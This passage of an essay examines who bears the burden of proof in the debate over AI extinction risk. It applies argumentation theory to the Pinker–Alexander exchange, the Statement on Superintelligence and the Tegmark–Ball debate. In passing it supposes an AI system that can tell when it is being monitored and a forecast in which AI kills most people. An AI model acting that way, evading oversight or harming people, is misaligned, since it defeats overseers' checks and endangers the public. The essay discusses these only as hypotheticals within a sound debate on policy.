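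Saying "This system could kill people" is more like telling a skater that the ice is thin than making an accusation, because the speaker doesn't claim that anyone has done anything. Kauffeld and Goodwin suggest that someone who gives a warning takes responsibility for alarming the listener. If so, she should have looked into the danger as carefully as she reasonably could, but she need not prove that anyone will die. If she instead accused the company of hiding a dangerous test result, she would need firmer evidence and the company would owe her an answer. When Coxon resigned, he both warned of extinction and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives.

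The builder is proposing something, and Kauffeld thinks a proposer owes listeners a prima facie case, one that looks adequate until somebody answers it, partly because the proposer is asking for their time and attention. A proposer who has made such a case is in a strong position to call for a decision. Johnson (1999), in *Commentary on Kauffeld*, finds this promising but points out that Kauffeld does not say what makes a case look adequate. The builder's case would seem inadequate if it ignored an objection that everyone in the room already knew about.

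Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, make a finer distinction between recommending an action and merely proposing it as an option. Someone who says "we should build this system" is recommending it and must show that the company ought to build it. Someone who says "we could build this system" is only proposing it, and must show only that the company can or may build it. The builder could therefore reduce his burden by making the weaker suggestion, but he would then have given his colleagues no reason to choose it.

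The weakness of placing burdens this way is that people often disguise what they are doing. "I'm only asking whether you tested it" can be a sincere question or an accusation. The two colleagues may have to settle what the warner meant before they can tell what burden she has.

### A choice between political presumptions

G. Thomas Goodnight, a rhetoric scholar, treated the choice of who must argue first as a question of political philosophy in "The Liberal and the Conservative Presumptions" (*Proceedings of the Summer Conference on Argumentation, 1979*, edited by Rhodes and Newell, 1980). A conservative presumption protects existing arrangements because change may destroy something valuable, while a liberal presumption favours reform because leaving things as they are can also do harm. Goodnight connected the choice of presumption with risk and with the kinds of error people find acceptable,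 which differ with their politics.

Under a conservative presumption, the builder must show that the new system is worth the disruption, while under a liberal one, the person warning of risk must show why the company should hold back something that might improve people's lives. These labels do not correspond exactly to political parties or to the two camps in the AI debate. Someone can resist new regulation because they are conservative about the law, yet welcome technology that would transform the rest of society.

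If the choice is political, neither colleague can settle it by saying that the burden lies elsewhere. They would have to defend their attitudes to risk, which could take as long as arguing about the system itself. But a political preference would not always excuse someone from arguing. A builder who conceded that the system would probably kill thousands of people would still have to defend it, even if he declared himself in favour of progress.

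### When unequal burdens make sense

Dare and Kingsbury question whether one side should have a heavier burden. When people want to know what is true, they argue, everyone who makes a claim should normally give reasons for it. Unequal burdens belong mostly to activities with some other main aim. In a formal debate, for example, even a terrible argument stands until the opposing team rebuts it, because the judges are comparing performances. Courts also have aims besides finding the truth, so they may exclude evidence that would help establish it. A New Zealand court dismissed a marijuana possession charge against Chris Fowlie because the search had been unreasonable, even though police had found the drug in his pocket.

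Safety is another such aim. In one of their examples, a handyman's ladder is too short to reach the gutters he has come to clean, so he accepts the homeowner's. If he asks whether it is safe, the owner should have to show that it is, because "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". Price's argument for a low bar rests on the same idea, that one mistake can be much worse than the other. On this view, the builder must show that the system is safe enough to build. If the colleagues only want to know whether it could kill people, both should offer whatever reasons they have.

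Dare and Kingsbury illustrate the harm of unequal burdens with the history of stomach ulcers, in which doctors demanded too much evidence for a new theory and too little for the old one. In 1983, when doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link with a bacterium. An Australian medical society rejected Marshall's study for its annual meeting, although it turned away only eight of 67 submissions. A trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

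The doctors did have some reason to be cautious. According to a critic whom Dare and Kingsbury quote, the existing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers with few side effects, while the antibiotics had known side effects. Doctors could therefore reasonably be slow to change the treatment, but this gave them no reason to doubt that the bacterium caused ulcers. Similarly, a company could refuse to build an AI system until someone had shown it to be safe, while keeping an open mind about whether it was dangerous.

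Dare and Kingsbury also allow unequal burdens where they help people find the truth. A person buying a used car usually has to check it for faults, because the seller, who knows the car better, has a motive to hide them. Taxpayers have to prove their own income because they keep the records. American courts also consider who has the evidence, along with policy and probability, according to *Understanding Evidence* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018). A company that builds an AI system resembles both the car seller and the taxpayer, since it knows the most about the system and has a motive to play down its faults. It would make sense for the company to hand over its test records and for someone else to check them.

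Dare and Kingsbury's rule is the most useful of these for AI, because it requires people to say what they are trying to achieve before they assign the burden. It does not always favour the person giving the warning. If the system would design vaccines, not building it could also lead to deaths, and the comparison with the ladder would be much less clear.

### How the rules disagree

The table shows who would have to argue first if the system did not exist yet and the company could legally build it.

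| Rule | Who must argue first |
|---|---|
| Whately: what exists stands | The builder, who wants something new; the warner, if she wants a new restriction |
| Whoever asserts must prove | Both, each for their own claim |
| Rescher: the plausible and normal stand | The warner, if similar systems are normally harmless; the builder, if they often do harm |
| Kauffeld: the speech act decides | Both; he owes a case for building, and she owes a careful look at the danger |
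| Goodnight: politics decides | The builder, on a conservative presumption; the warner, on a liberal one |
| Dare and Kingsbury: the aim decides | The builder, if the aim is safety; both, if the aim is truth |

These writers differ partly because they were trying to prevent different mistakes. Whately wanted to spare people from having to defend every settled arrangement against every challenger, and Dare and Kingsbury wanted to keep the handyman from falling. *Argumentation theory without presumptions* proposes a more radical explanation, that theories of presumption vary so much because the notion is a by-product of other principles. If that is right, saying "the presumption is on my side" adds nothing to the reasons behind it, and the two colleagues would do better to state those reasons directly.

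### Which status quo?

Whately's row has two verdicts because "what exists" could mean either the world as it is now, without the system, or the current law, under which the company may build it. A warner who asks for a ban is defending the first and the builder is defending the second, so both can truthfully claim to defend the status quo.

For new medicines, both readings usually require the manufacturer to argue first, because the drug is not on sale and the law forbids selling it without approval. The readings conflict wherever companies need no permission to build an AI system. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, for instance, would preserve a world without superintelligence by ending the freedom to create it.

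The status quo could also be a trend, but Whately's argument can hardly support this. AI companies keep releasing more capable models, so someone might say that progress is what exists and a pause would be the change. Whately favoured existing things because change is not good in itself, and this status quo consists of constant change.

People can easily talk past each other in this situation. *Guilty Until Proven Innocent?* (Foust, 2025) finds a similar problem in the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, after Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault. Democrats and Republicans relied on different presumptions without explaining why theirs was better or giving the audience a clear standard for judging. Foust recommends that opponents work out how each other understands the burden of proof and openly compare that with their own understanding.

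For the builder and the warner, that means asking what change each of them wants. If they are deciding whether their company should build the system, the builder wants the change and should explain why building it would be better than going without it. If they are discussing whether the government should forbid the system, the warner wants to change the present law and should explain why. The builder could lose the first argument and still win the second, because the state should not necessarily ban every system that isn't worth building.

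Who must argue first under Whately's rule also depends on timing. Once the company has released the system and millions of people use it, the system is part of the status quo, and the warner would have to argue for withdrawing it. A company could therefore gain the presumption just by releasing its system quickly. That would not make the system any safer, and Whately would have had to agree, since he did not think that a presumption made a claim more probable.

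## Following the burden as the argument goes back and forth

Suppose the builder agrees to go first and says the system will be safe because the company's monitoring will catch any misbehaviour. The warner can ask him how he knows, or she can tell him he is wrong. The two replies may sound alike in a heated meeting, but she has a claim of her own to defend only if she tells him he is wrong.

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, argumentation theorists in Amsterdam, based a set of rules on this difference. In their approach, pragma-dialectics, an argument is a procedure in which people test a claim to settle a disagreement about it. Walton worked on the same problem but paid more attention to how burdens shift between the two sides after each exchange.

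### Doubting and denying

Pragma-dialectics uses the version of "whoever asserts must prove" that exempts people who only doubt. According to van Eemeren and Houtlosser's *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (2001), a speaker must defend a standpoint once someone challenges it, until she has defended it successfully or withdrawn it. So if the warner says that the monitoring will fail, she must give reasons for that, and the builder must still give reasons for his own claim.

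Some of the rules protect the person answering. He has to address only objections that somebody has raised, and he doesn't have to repeat a successful defence for the same opponent on the same premises. Neither side has to defend statements that both accept at the outset.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call a dispute mixed when the two sides hold contrary standpoints, and non-mixed when one side has a standpoint and the other only doubts it. Walton (1988) makes nearly the same distinction in *Burden of Proof*. A defence lawyer, for example, can win by finding weaknesses in the prosecution's case, without proving that someone else committed the crime. In a mixed dispute, each side must give a good argument for its own standpoint, even if the other side's argument is bad.

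Much of the public argument about extinction from AI mixes requests for evidence with claims that need their own defence. Ball criticised the warnings under the headline *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, with a subheading that calls the danger a story imposed by the AI industry. Anyone who endorses both must defend a prediction that AI won't kill us and a claim about the industry's conduct. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, introduces Kaplan as someone who thinks the "doomers" are wrong, which is also a denial that needs defence. A request for "receipts" like Lorenz's does not.

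*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) is harder to place. It is an interview with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks, according to the episode's description, that the arguments for extinction "deserve a lot more scrutiny". Anyone can ask for scrutiny without taking on a burden of proof, but someone who claims, as in the title, that the predictions don't add up has to show where they go wrong. That is still easier than showing that AI will not kill us, because a prediction based on bad reasoning can come true anyway.

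Van Eemeren and Houtlosser count it as a fallacy to present a denial as mere doubt. People are tempted to do this because someone who only doubts has nothing to prove. One test is to ask what a critic of warnings about AI would tell the public if the warnings were all withdrawn. A critic who only doubted them would have nothing left to say, but one who would still tell people not to worry has a standpoint to defend. Similarly, a campaigner may say she is only asking companies to prove that their systems are safe. If she would call the systems deadly whatever the companies replied, she also has a claim to defend.

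### Who goes first in a mixed dispute

In a mixed dispute, both sides have a burden of proof, so telling the other side that it has one settles very little. They still need to decide who should argue first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser suggest beginning with whichever standpoint is easier to defend, and they point out that civil law makes a similar allowance for facts that are hard to prove because they are negative. The warner would then usually go first if she claims only that a system could cause harm, since one convincing example would be enough. But Van Eemeren and Houtlosser admit that the principle works only when both sides agree to apply it. Whately's presumption does not settle the order either when people disagree about the status quo. *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion about everyday disputes without a presumed status quo.

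A later paper, van Eemeren and Houtlosser's *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002), traces how the order of defence becomes a problem. Suppose the warner challenges the builder to defend his claim that the system is safe. He refuses and, when she asks why, challenges her to defend her claim that it is dangerous. She can accept and go first. If she also refuses and he asks why, she may not challenge him again, because that was how she began. She can only propose that they discuss who should start. The rule is modest, but it stops the two from endlessly demanding proof from each other.

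Van Eemeren and Houtlosser decide who should defend their position first by looking at what the two people took for granted before they disagreed. In one example, a speaker finds a vase broken and tells someone, "You dropped it!" When he denies it, she demands that he convince her. They think she is wrong to make him go first, because her accusation upsets the terms on which the two had been dealing with each other. In another example, someone says that a train leaves at ten and the listener says it leaves at twenty past nine. Here the listener should go first, because the speaker had no reason to expect opposition to an ordinary piece of information, and the listener's objection upset those terms.

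Both people in the train example still have to defend what they said, but the listener has to go first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call this duty the "burden of initiative". Once the listener has justified his objection, it is the speaker's turn.

By this reasoning, a researcher who tells a television audience that AI could kill everyone should expect to defend that claim first, because most viewers don't already accept it. A visitor who tells a meeting of alignment researchers that there is nothing to worry about should also go first. The rule works best in a group whose members know what they all accept, and it is much harder to apply to a worldwide public debate.

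### How burdens move

Walton distinguishes a global burden, which the parties fix at the start of an argument, from local burdens, which attach to single moves and come and go as the argument proceeds. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) defines the global burden by who is taking part, which claim each of them has to prove or cast doubt on, and what standard of proof they must reach. At the end, people judge the argument by whether each side has met its global burden.

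A local burden can also lapse because nobody notices it. In Walton's example, a speaker in parliament asks why his constituents are the targets of "such savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The minister answers that the government is doing its best to retrain workers. He doesn't challenge "savage and unacceptable", which the questioner would then have had to support. An AI executive who is asked why his company is gambling with people's lives makes the same mistake if he replies only with a list of safety measures.

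On Walton's account, the global burden depends on the claims at issue, the rules of the discussion, how plausible each claim is at the outset, and any special concern such as safety. The rules can matter a great deal. On the Canadian television programme *The Great Debate*, for example, the audience voted before and after the speeches, and whoever gained support won. A speaker with an unpopular view could therefore win while most of the audience still rejected it.

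Walton says that a good argument shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser disagree: they think the speaker keeps the burden until the end and only the initiative passes to the other side. Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, resolve much of this disagreement by adding a third kind of burden to the burdens of production and persuasion. They take it from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who build logical models of legal reasoning.

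In their example, the prosecution in a murder trial has given evidence that the defendant killed someone intentionally. The defendant then produces evidence that it was self-defence. If the prosecution says nothing more, it will probably lose. If it answers with good evidence against self-defence, the defendant will probably lose unless he replies. This need to respond or risk losing is the *tactical burden*, and it passes back and forth between the two sides. The burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution throughout.

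When people in ordinary arguments say that the burden has shifted, they usually mean the tactical burden. The warner may have given a good reason to think the monitoring will fail, so the builder will look foolish if he does not answer it. But that does not mean she has shown the system to be dangerous, and she may still have most of her case to prove.

### Presumption as a move

Walton treats presuming as a speech act, like accusing or proposing, and sets out when it succeeds. Suppose the builder says, "Let's take it that the monitoring works," because he wants to go on to argue for releasing the system. Macagno (2010), in *Dialectical and Heuristic Arguments*, lists Walton's conditions, which in this case come to the following:

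1. The builder and the warner are in a dialogue, and the assumption would help the reasoning move forward.
2. The builder puts the assumption forward, either openly or as an unstated step in his argument, and the warner has a chance to reject it. If she lets it pass, both of them are committed to it.
3. Either of them can overturn it later, but only by showing that this case is exceptional or that new evidence has proved the assumption false. Otherwise the warner must leave it in place long enough for the builder to use it.
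4. When he introduces the assumption, the builder has to show that it is useful. Once it is in place, the warner has to supply the reasons if she wants to overturn it.

The burden shifts to the warner if she doesn't challenge the assumption that the monitoring works. She could have asked at the start why she should accept it, but after letting it pass she has to show that the monitoring doesn't work. People on both sides therefore have good reason to listen for unstated assumptions.

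Macagno adds that a presumption needs some grounds. Anyone can *assume* that Bob is ill for the sake of argument, but it would be odd to say, "I presume that Bob is ill, though there is no reason to think so." The builder would therefore need some grounds, such as a record of problems the monitoring had caught.

An opponent can attack a presumption in two ways, which Macagno illustrates with an American case about a missing husband. Mr Miller left home in May 1957, telephoned his wife several days later and then disappeared. She asked a court to presume that he was dead. An opponent could attack the fact behind the presumption, for example by producing a recent letter from him. Or the opponent could attack the conclusion by showing that Miller had told his wife he meant to begin a new life in California. Likewise, if the builder relies on last year's record, the warner can show that last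 year's monitoring missed several problems. Or she can accept the record but argue that the new system, unlike the old one, can tell when it is being monitored.

Sometimes an argument stalls because people cannot agree who has the burden of proof. Walton's remedy is a *metadialogue*, an idea he took from the logician Erik Krabbe. The two people stop arguing about the system, hold a separate discussion about who has to prove what, and then resume the original argument under the rule they agreed on. Walton thinks they may need to do this at any stage, especially in the middle, where local burdens shift most often.

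Someone has to argue first in the metadialogue too, and a stubborn opponent could stay there indefinitely. But people who disagree about extinction may still be able to agree on whose turn it is to give an argument.

### Pinker and Alexander, turn by turn

Pinker's exchange with Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of these rules because both men write clearly and answered each other at length. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with an ending in which AI exterminates humanity. The two had already argued in 2022 about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. In Scott Aaronson's account of that exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. GPT-3 was a leading model at the time.

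On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" long enough and should now defend his position in a public debate. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he called public debates a spectator sport and denied having called Alexander names. But he repeated that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

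Calling a scenario "preposterous" is a much stronger claim than calling it "unproven". Pinker had therefore taken a standpoint, and Alexander was entitled to ask him to defend it, though not on a stage, since written arguments would meet the burden just as well. Pinker only had to defend the claim that most scenarios are preposterous, so one believable scenario would not refute him. But one believable scenario would be enough to show that AI might kill everyone, so he cannot rule that out by showing that most scenarios are preposterous.

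The first of Pinker's four arguments was that people who predict doom wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can gain knowledge of the world only from observation and experiment.

Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He then argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will be more intelligent than people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but wrote that "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below the human level.

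This is a presumption in Walton's sense. Each generation of models has improved on the last, so Alexander presumes that the next ones will too, and he challenges Pinker to give a reason for an exception. In support, he says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models would get much better, and that they did each time. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, but an internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

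That record is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level, at least in mathematics. But having no reason to put the ceiling there is not a reason to put it higher. If nobody knows where progress will stop, it might stop before AI could overpower humanity. Alexander said flatly that AI will exceed human intelligence, so he needs positive reasons to expect that. The long run of improvement provides many of them, but it does not establish a probability of extinction.

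Alexander also defended the idea that intelligence is general. He cited studies that found a common factor behind the mental abilities of rats and other animals, and he noted that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. The comparison between AI models is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models are generally larger and have had more training, so they would probably improve at many things together even if the abilities were separate.

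Alexander may not need intelligence to be a single quantity. An AI could be a bundle of separate mechanisms, as Pinker thinks, and still be better than people at planning, persuasion and biology. For his first argument to count against extinction, Pinker has to name an ability that AI would need to cause it and explain why AI will lack that ability. His remark about observation and experiment is a start, because a system that must wait for slow experiments cannot learn everything overnight. Alexander cannot answer that remark by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6. He would have to show that an AI could run the experiments quickly or do great harm without them.

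His letter also accused Pinker of writing about AI in a dishonourable way. That accusation needs evidence about what Pinker wrote and how he treated his opponents, and proving it would not show anything about what AI will do.

Pinker's next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November and opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He reported that Alexander had put the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a mock verdict in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker calling such odds "moods with decimal points".

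Alexander should explain where his odds come from, as should anyone who publishes a probability, but he doesn't have to defend every detail of *AI 2027*, because he could be right about the odds even if nothing in that story came true. Pinker also mentioned that 2027, then six weeks away, had been the forecasters' most likely year when they published. That could not have been their date for extinction, because people die in mid-2030 in the passage he quotes.

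Pinker's complaint about the odds also applies to him. Someone who calls most of the scenarios preposterous is judging them very improbable, even if he never gives a number. If Alexander has to explain why he says one in four and not one in forty, Pinker has to explain why he thinks the chance is negligible, if he does.

| Turn | What he asserts | What he then owes |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, 26 September | Most extinction scenarios are preposterous. Intelligence is not a single quantity. | Reasons for thinking them so improbable, and an ability that AI would need for a catastrophe but will lack |
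| Alexander, 6 October | AI will become more intelligent than people. Nobody has a compelling reason to place a ceiling at the human level. | Positive reasons to expect progress to continue past that level, and evidence for his accusation |
| Pinker, 23 November | Alexander's odds are "moods with decimal points". | Reasons for thinking the odds baseless, and a better basis for his own judgement |

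The tactical burden was on Pinker after Alexander's letter, because Pinker needed a reason for progress to stop. After Pinker's reply, Alexander had the tactical burden on the question of the odds. Neither man got rid of the burden he started with. According to Robbins, they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, so their dispute is narrower than its tone suggests.

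### Whether the burden matters outside court

Some scholars doubt that tracking the burden of proof is worthwhile. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation*, point out that a court has to reach a practical decision, while the aim of a discussion is often just to change how confident people are. It may then not matter whether their confidence passes a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction from AI, reads both men's letters and ends up at 8%. She has learned something even though neither man has proved his case, and she has little use for a ruling on who had the burden.

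This seems right about thresholds. Alexander thinks AI probably won't kill everyone, so it would be silly to complain that he hasn't proved it will.

Walton and Macagno defend applying the burden of proof outside court with an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and an opponent wants to stop it. The investor will keep his money unless someone convinces him that the property is profitable, so the owner loses if nobody speaks. Wigmore called this the risk of nonpersuasion. The opponent also takes some risk by saying nothing, because he cannot tell how little it might take to convince the investor.

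The example shows that burdens of proof exist outside court. But the investor has a decision to make, so Hahn and Oaksford could accept the example without giving up their point. It fits arguments about AI policy better than arguments about what to believe. People who want a treaty to halt AI development are in the owner's position, because governments that remain unsure will probably not sign one.

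Aijaz and colleagues have a better reply for arguments about belief. They think the dialectical burden, the duty to give others evidence, can fall more heavily on one side even when everyone only wants the truth, because this saves time. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, asking for proof would normally waste time, but a listener who denies it should explain why. This argument doesn't depend on a threshold. The reader who moved from 5% to 8% could do so only because Pinker and Alexander gave her reasons, and she would have learned more if each had answered the other's best point.

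A different worry is that challenges are easy to make. "Shifting the Burden of Proof?" (2009), by the philosopher Michael Rescorla, defends the view that any assertion needs a defence once someone challenges it. Robert Brandom and Michael Williams, among others, think that some assertions can stand until the challenger gives a reason to doubt them. Under Rescorla's rule, a critic could keep asking "why?" indefinitely, because every defence contains new assertions. Pragma-dialecticians start from much the same rule, but they let the two sides agree on premises that neither will question, and they don't allow a critic to keep repeating a question that the other side has already answered well.

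Alexander treated it as common sense that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. Pinker had given a reason to question such comparisons, so on either view Alexander had to answer, and he did. The views differ when a critic gives no reason. If someone writes "prove it" beside every sentence of an AI company's safety report, then on Brandom and Williams's view the company could leave many of those notes unanswered until the critic says what is wrong. On Rescorla's view, the company would have to defend each sentence it wanted to keep, except perhaps those the critic had already accepted.

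## Testing each side's claim to be the default position

People on both sides of the AI debate also try to put the burden of proof on their opponents from the start by calling their own position the default. Those who fear AI say whoever makes a dangerous product must show it is safe. Those who doubt the danger say people may build what they like until someone shows it does harm. Real institutions provide precedents for both rules. Four questions help test such claims.

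1. Is the claim about what to believe or what to do? A law against selling untested drugs is no evidence that a particular drug is harmful.
2. Does it describe the starting point neutrally? "Reckless experiment" and "ordinary progress" could be names for the same research, and each takes a side.
3. Would the speaker accept the same rule for a comparable technology?
4. Does it say what would meet the burden? If no evidence could, the demand for proof is really a refusal.

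### Developers as manufacturers

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2021) places the broadest burden of proof on developers. He thinks AI developers, like the makers of any other product, must show that their product will be safe, however capable it becomes, whatever it learns and however long people use it.

As a rule about what companies may sell, this is a practical burden. But Yampolskiy adds that the developers are often the people who doubt the risk, and his paper is about overcoming such doubts. A developer's duty to test a product does not apply to everyone who thinks the product is harmless. Pinker, for example, does not make AI systems, so he has to defend only his own claims.

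Other manufacturers do not carry such a heavy burden of proof. A carmaker does not have to show that its cars are safe when the driver is drunk. Yampolskiy himself complains that software companies make users accept terms that disclaim all responsibility. He could reply that software companies have been held to too low a standard, but he would then be proposing a new rule, which he could not justify by how people already treat products.

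He admits that the standard is very high and compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, which is impractical. He thinks the most anyone can hope to show is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", but a system with a 1% chance of behaving safely would pass that test. Developers would therefore find the first standard impossible to meet and the second very easy.

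Dangerous industries use a standard between these extremes. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), their developers commonly have to show that the risk falls below an acceptable threshold. Russell sets such a threshold for losing control of AI, at one in a hundred million a year. Yampolskiy quotes Russell's list of "instantly regrettable remarks" by AI researchers, which includes the remark that horses are stronger than people and nobody worries about proving that horses are safe. The comparison is poor because people know from long experience what a horse can do.

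MIT professor Max Tegmark compared AI with drugs and nuclear power in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, released late in 2025 as *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Tegmark said that drug companies have to run clinical trials, and that a nuclear company must calculate that its reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. In those industries the company chooses the design and independent experts judge the evidence, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own evidence. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a developer currently selects the risks to consider, sets the thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

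Ball replied that aviation regulators check particular things, such as the materials in a turbine and how its manufacturer manages risk, rather than asking anyone to prove that a plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write a list of such checks for a system that does almost every kind of intellectual work, and he expected a regulator with such a broad mandate to come under pressure to block AI that merely threatened jobs. These are good reasons to expect bad regulation, but they do not free developers of the burden of proof, since a company with a new kind of reactor could not win permission by pointing out that nobody knew how to assess it.

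Still, Tegmark has to show that AI belongs in the same category as reactors. Ball would rather compare it to the computers a sandwich shop uses to order ham, which don't need a license for that purpose. Tegmark therefore needs some evidence of danger before the rule for dangerous industries applies, although he would not need much under Price's argument for unequal burdens.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

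Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

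The Statement is plainly about action, but its supporters describe the starting point differently. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell, a signatory, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". On Russell's reading, the signatories want developers to meet an ordinary expectation, whereas on the other they want to take away a freedom that developers now have and, in Kauffeld's terms, owe a case for the proposal. The text uses the word "prohibition", which favours the second reading.

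Tegmark's use of the institute's opinion poll is also slanted. Only 5% of the Americans polled supported the status quo, which Hardin describes as unregulated development. Tegmark presented this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone who wants light regulation also rejects the status quo, and might not mind a race. A more relevant figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

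In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) explains why he signed the Statement. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met its two conditions. Probably none had to meet them. Drug regulators approve medicines without asking whether the public supports them, and they rely on their own experts' judgement of the trials, which other scientists may dispute. So the Statement sets a higher bar than the practices Tegmark compares it to. When Tegmark defended the Statement against Ball, he described a milder rule, under which independent experts weigh a system's benefits against its harms. He agreed with Ball that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. A signatory could answer that superintelligence might kill everyone and medicines would not, but that argument depends on the size of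 the danger and needs evidence about AI.

Unlike many people who demand proof, the signatories say what would end the prohibition, but it is less clear that anyone could meet that condition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus on AI risk because the two camps' worldviews differ too much for evidence to settle the matter. If they are right, the prohibition could stay in place even after the danger has passed.

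Ball had a related worry about what he called the "until proven safe" part of the Statement. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever, but he did not see how research could continue under this condition, since researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to test it. Mowshowitz agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and interprets the aim as reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That interpretation is sensible, but the Statement does not define an acceptable level.

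### Freedom to build until someone shows harm

Ball thinks people should be free to develop and release new technology unless they behave recklessly or with gross negligence, in which case the people they harm can sue. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy "is sort of meant to be reactive". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a more philosophical reason. They write that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they think estimates of extinction risk depend on such beliefs.

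Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could accept this principle, because it concerns what governments may do, not how dangerous AI is. The principle also leaves out some of the people affected, since a company that trains a superintelligence is acting on its own controversial belief that it can control the system, and everyone else shares the risk without having agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their principle is meant only for governments, which can send people to prison. But governments also have a duty to stop people from endangering each other.

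Few people would apply the rule to every technology. Tegmark pointed out that he may not start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, even if he promises to be careful. Ball agreed that lawsuits cannot deal with the largest risks, since a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the victims' losses unpaid. He also favours making DNA suppliers screen their orders for dangerous sequences. His disagreement with Tegmark is partly about evidence, because he has seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

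"Until someone shows harm" would be a hopeless standard for extinction. Ball's own change of mind suggests a better one, which is to name in advance what evidence would change one's view, and to choose evidence that can appear before anyone is hurt. In 2024, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he doubted that language models would soon give serious help with biological weapons. He said that a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his view. OpenAI released one, o1, at about the time the governor vetoed the bill, and Ball supported a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year.

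Past technology scares provide another argument for leaving developers alone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software on the grounds that it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government and the courts later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a senator drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online, but Congress passed a much narrower law. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any demonstrated harm, if it falls on toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking.

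These cases are good evidence that governments can overreach. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. People call an episode a "scare" only when they think the fear was exaggerated, so a list of scares leaves out the warnings that came true. *AI as Normal Technology* mentions steamboats, mines and meatpacking, industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. A fair record would include both kinds of case. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued in 2024 that no set of past events can establish the probability of extinction, so they could hardly use the scares to show that it is improbable.

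### AI as normal technology

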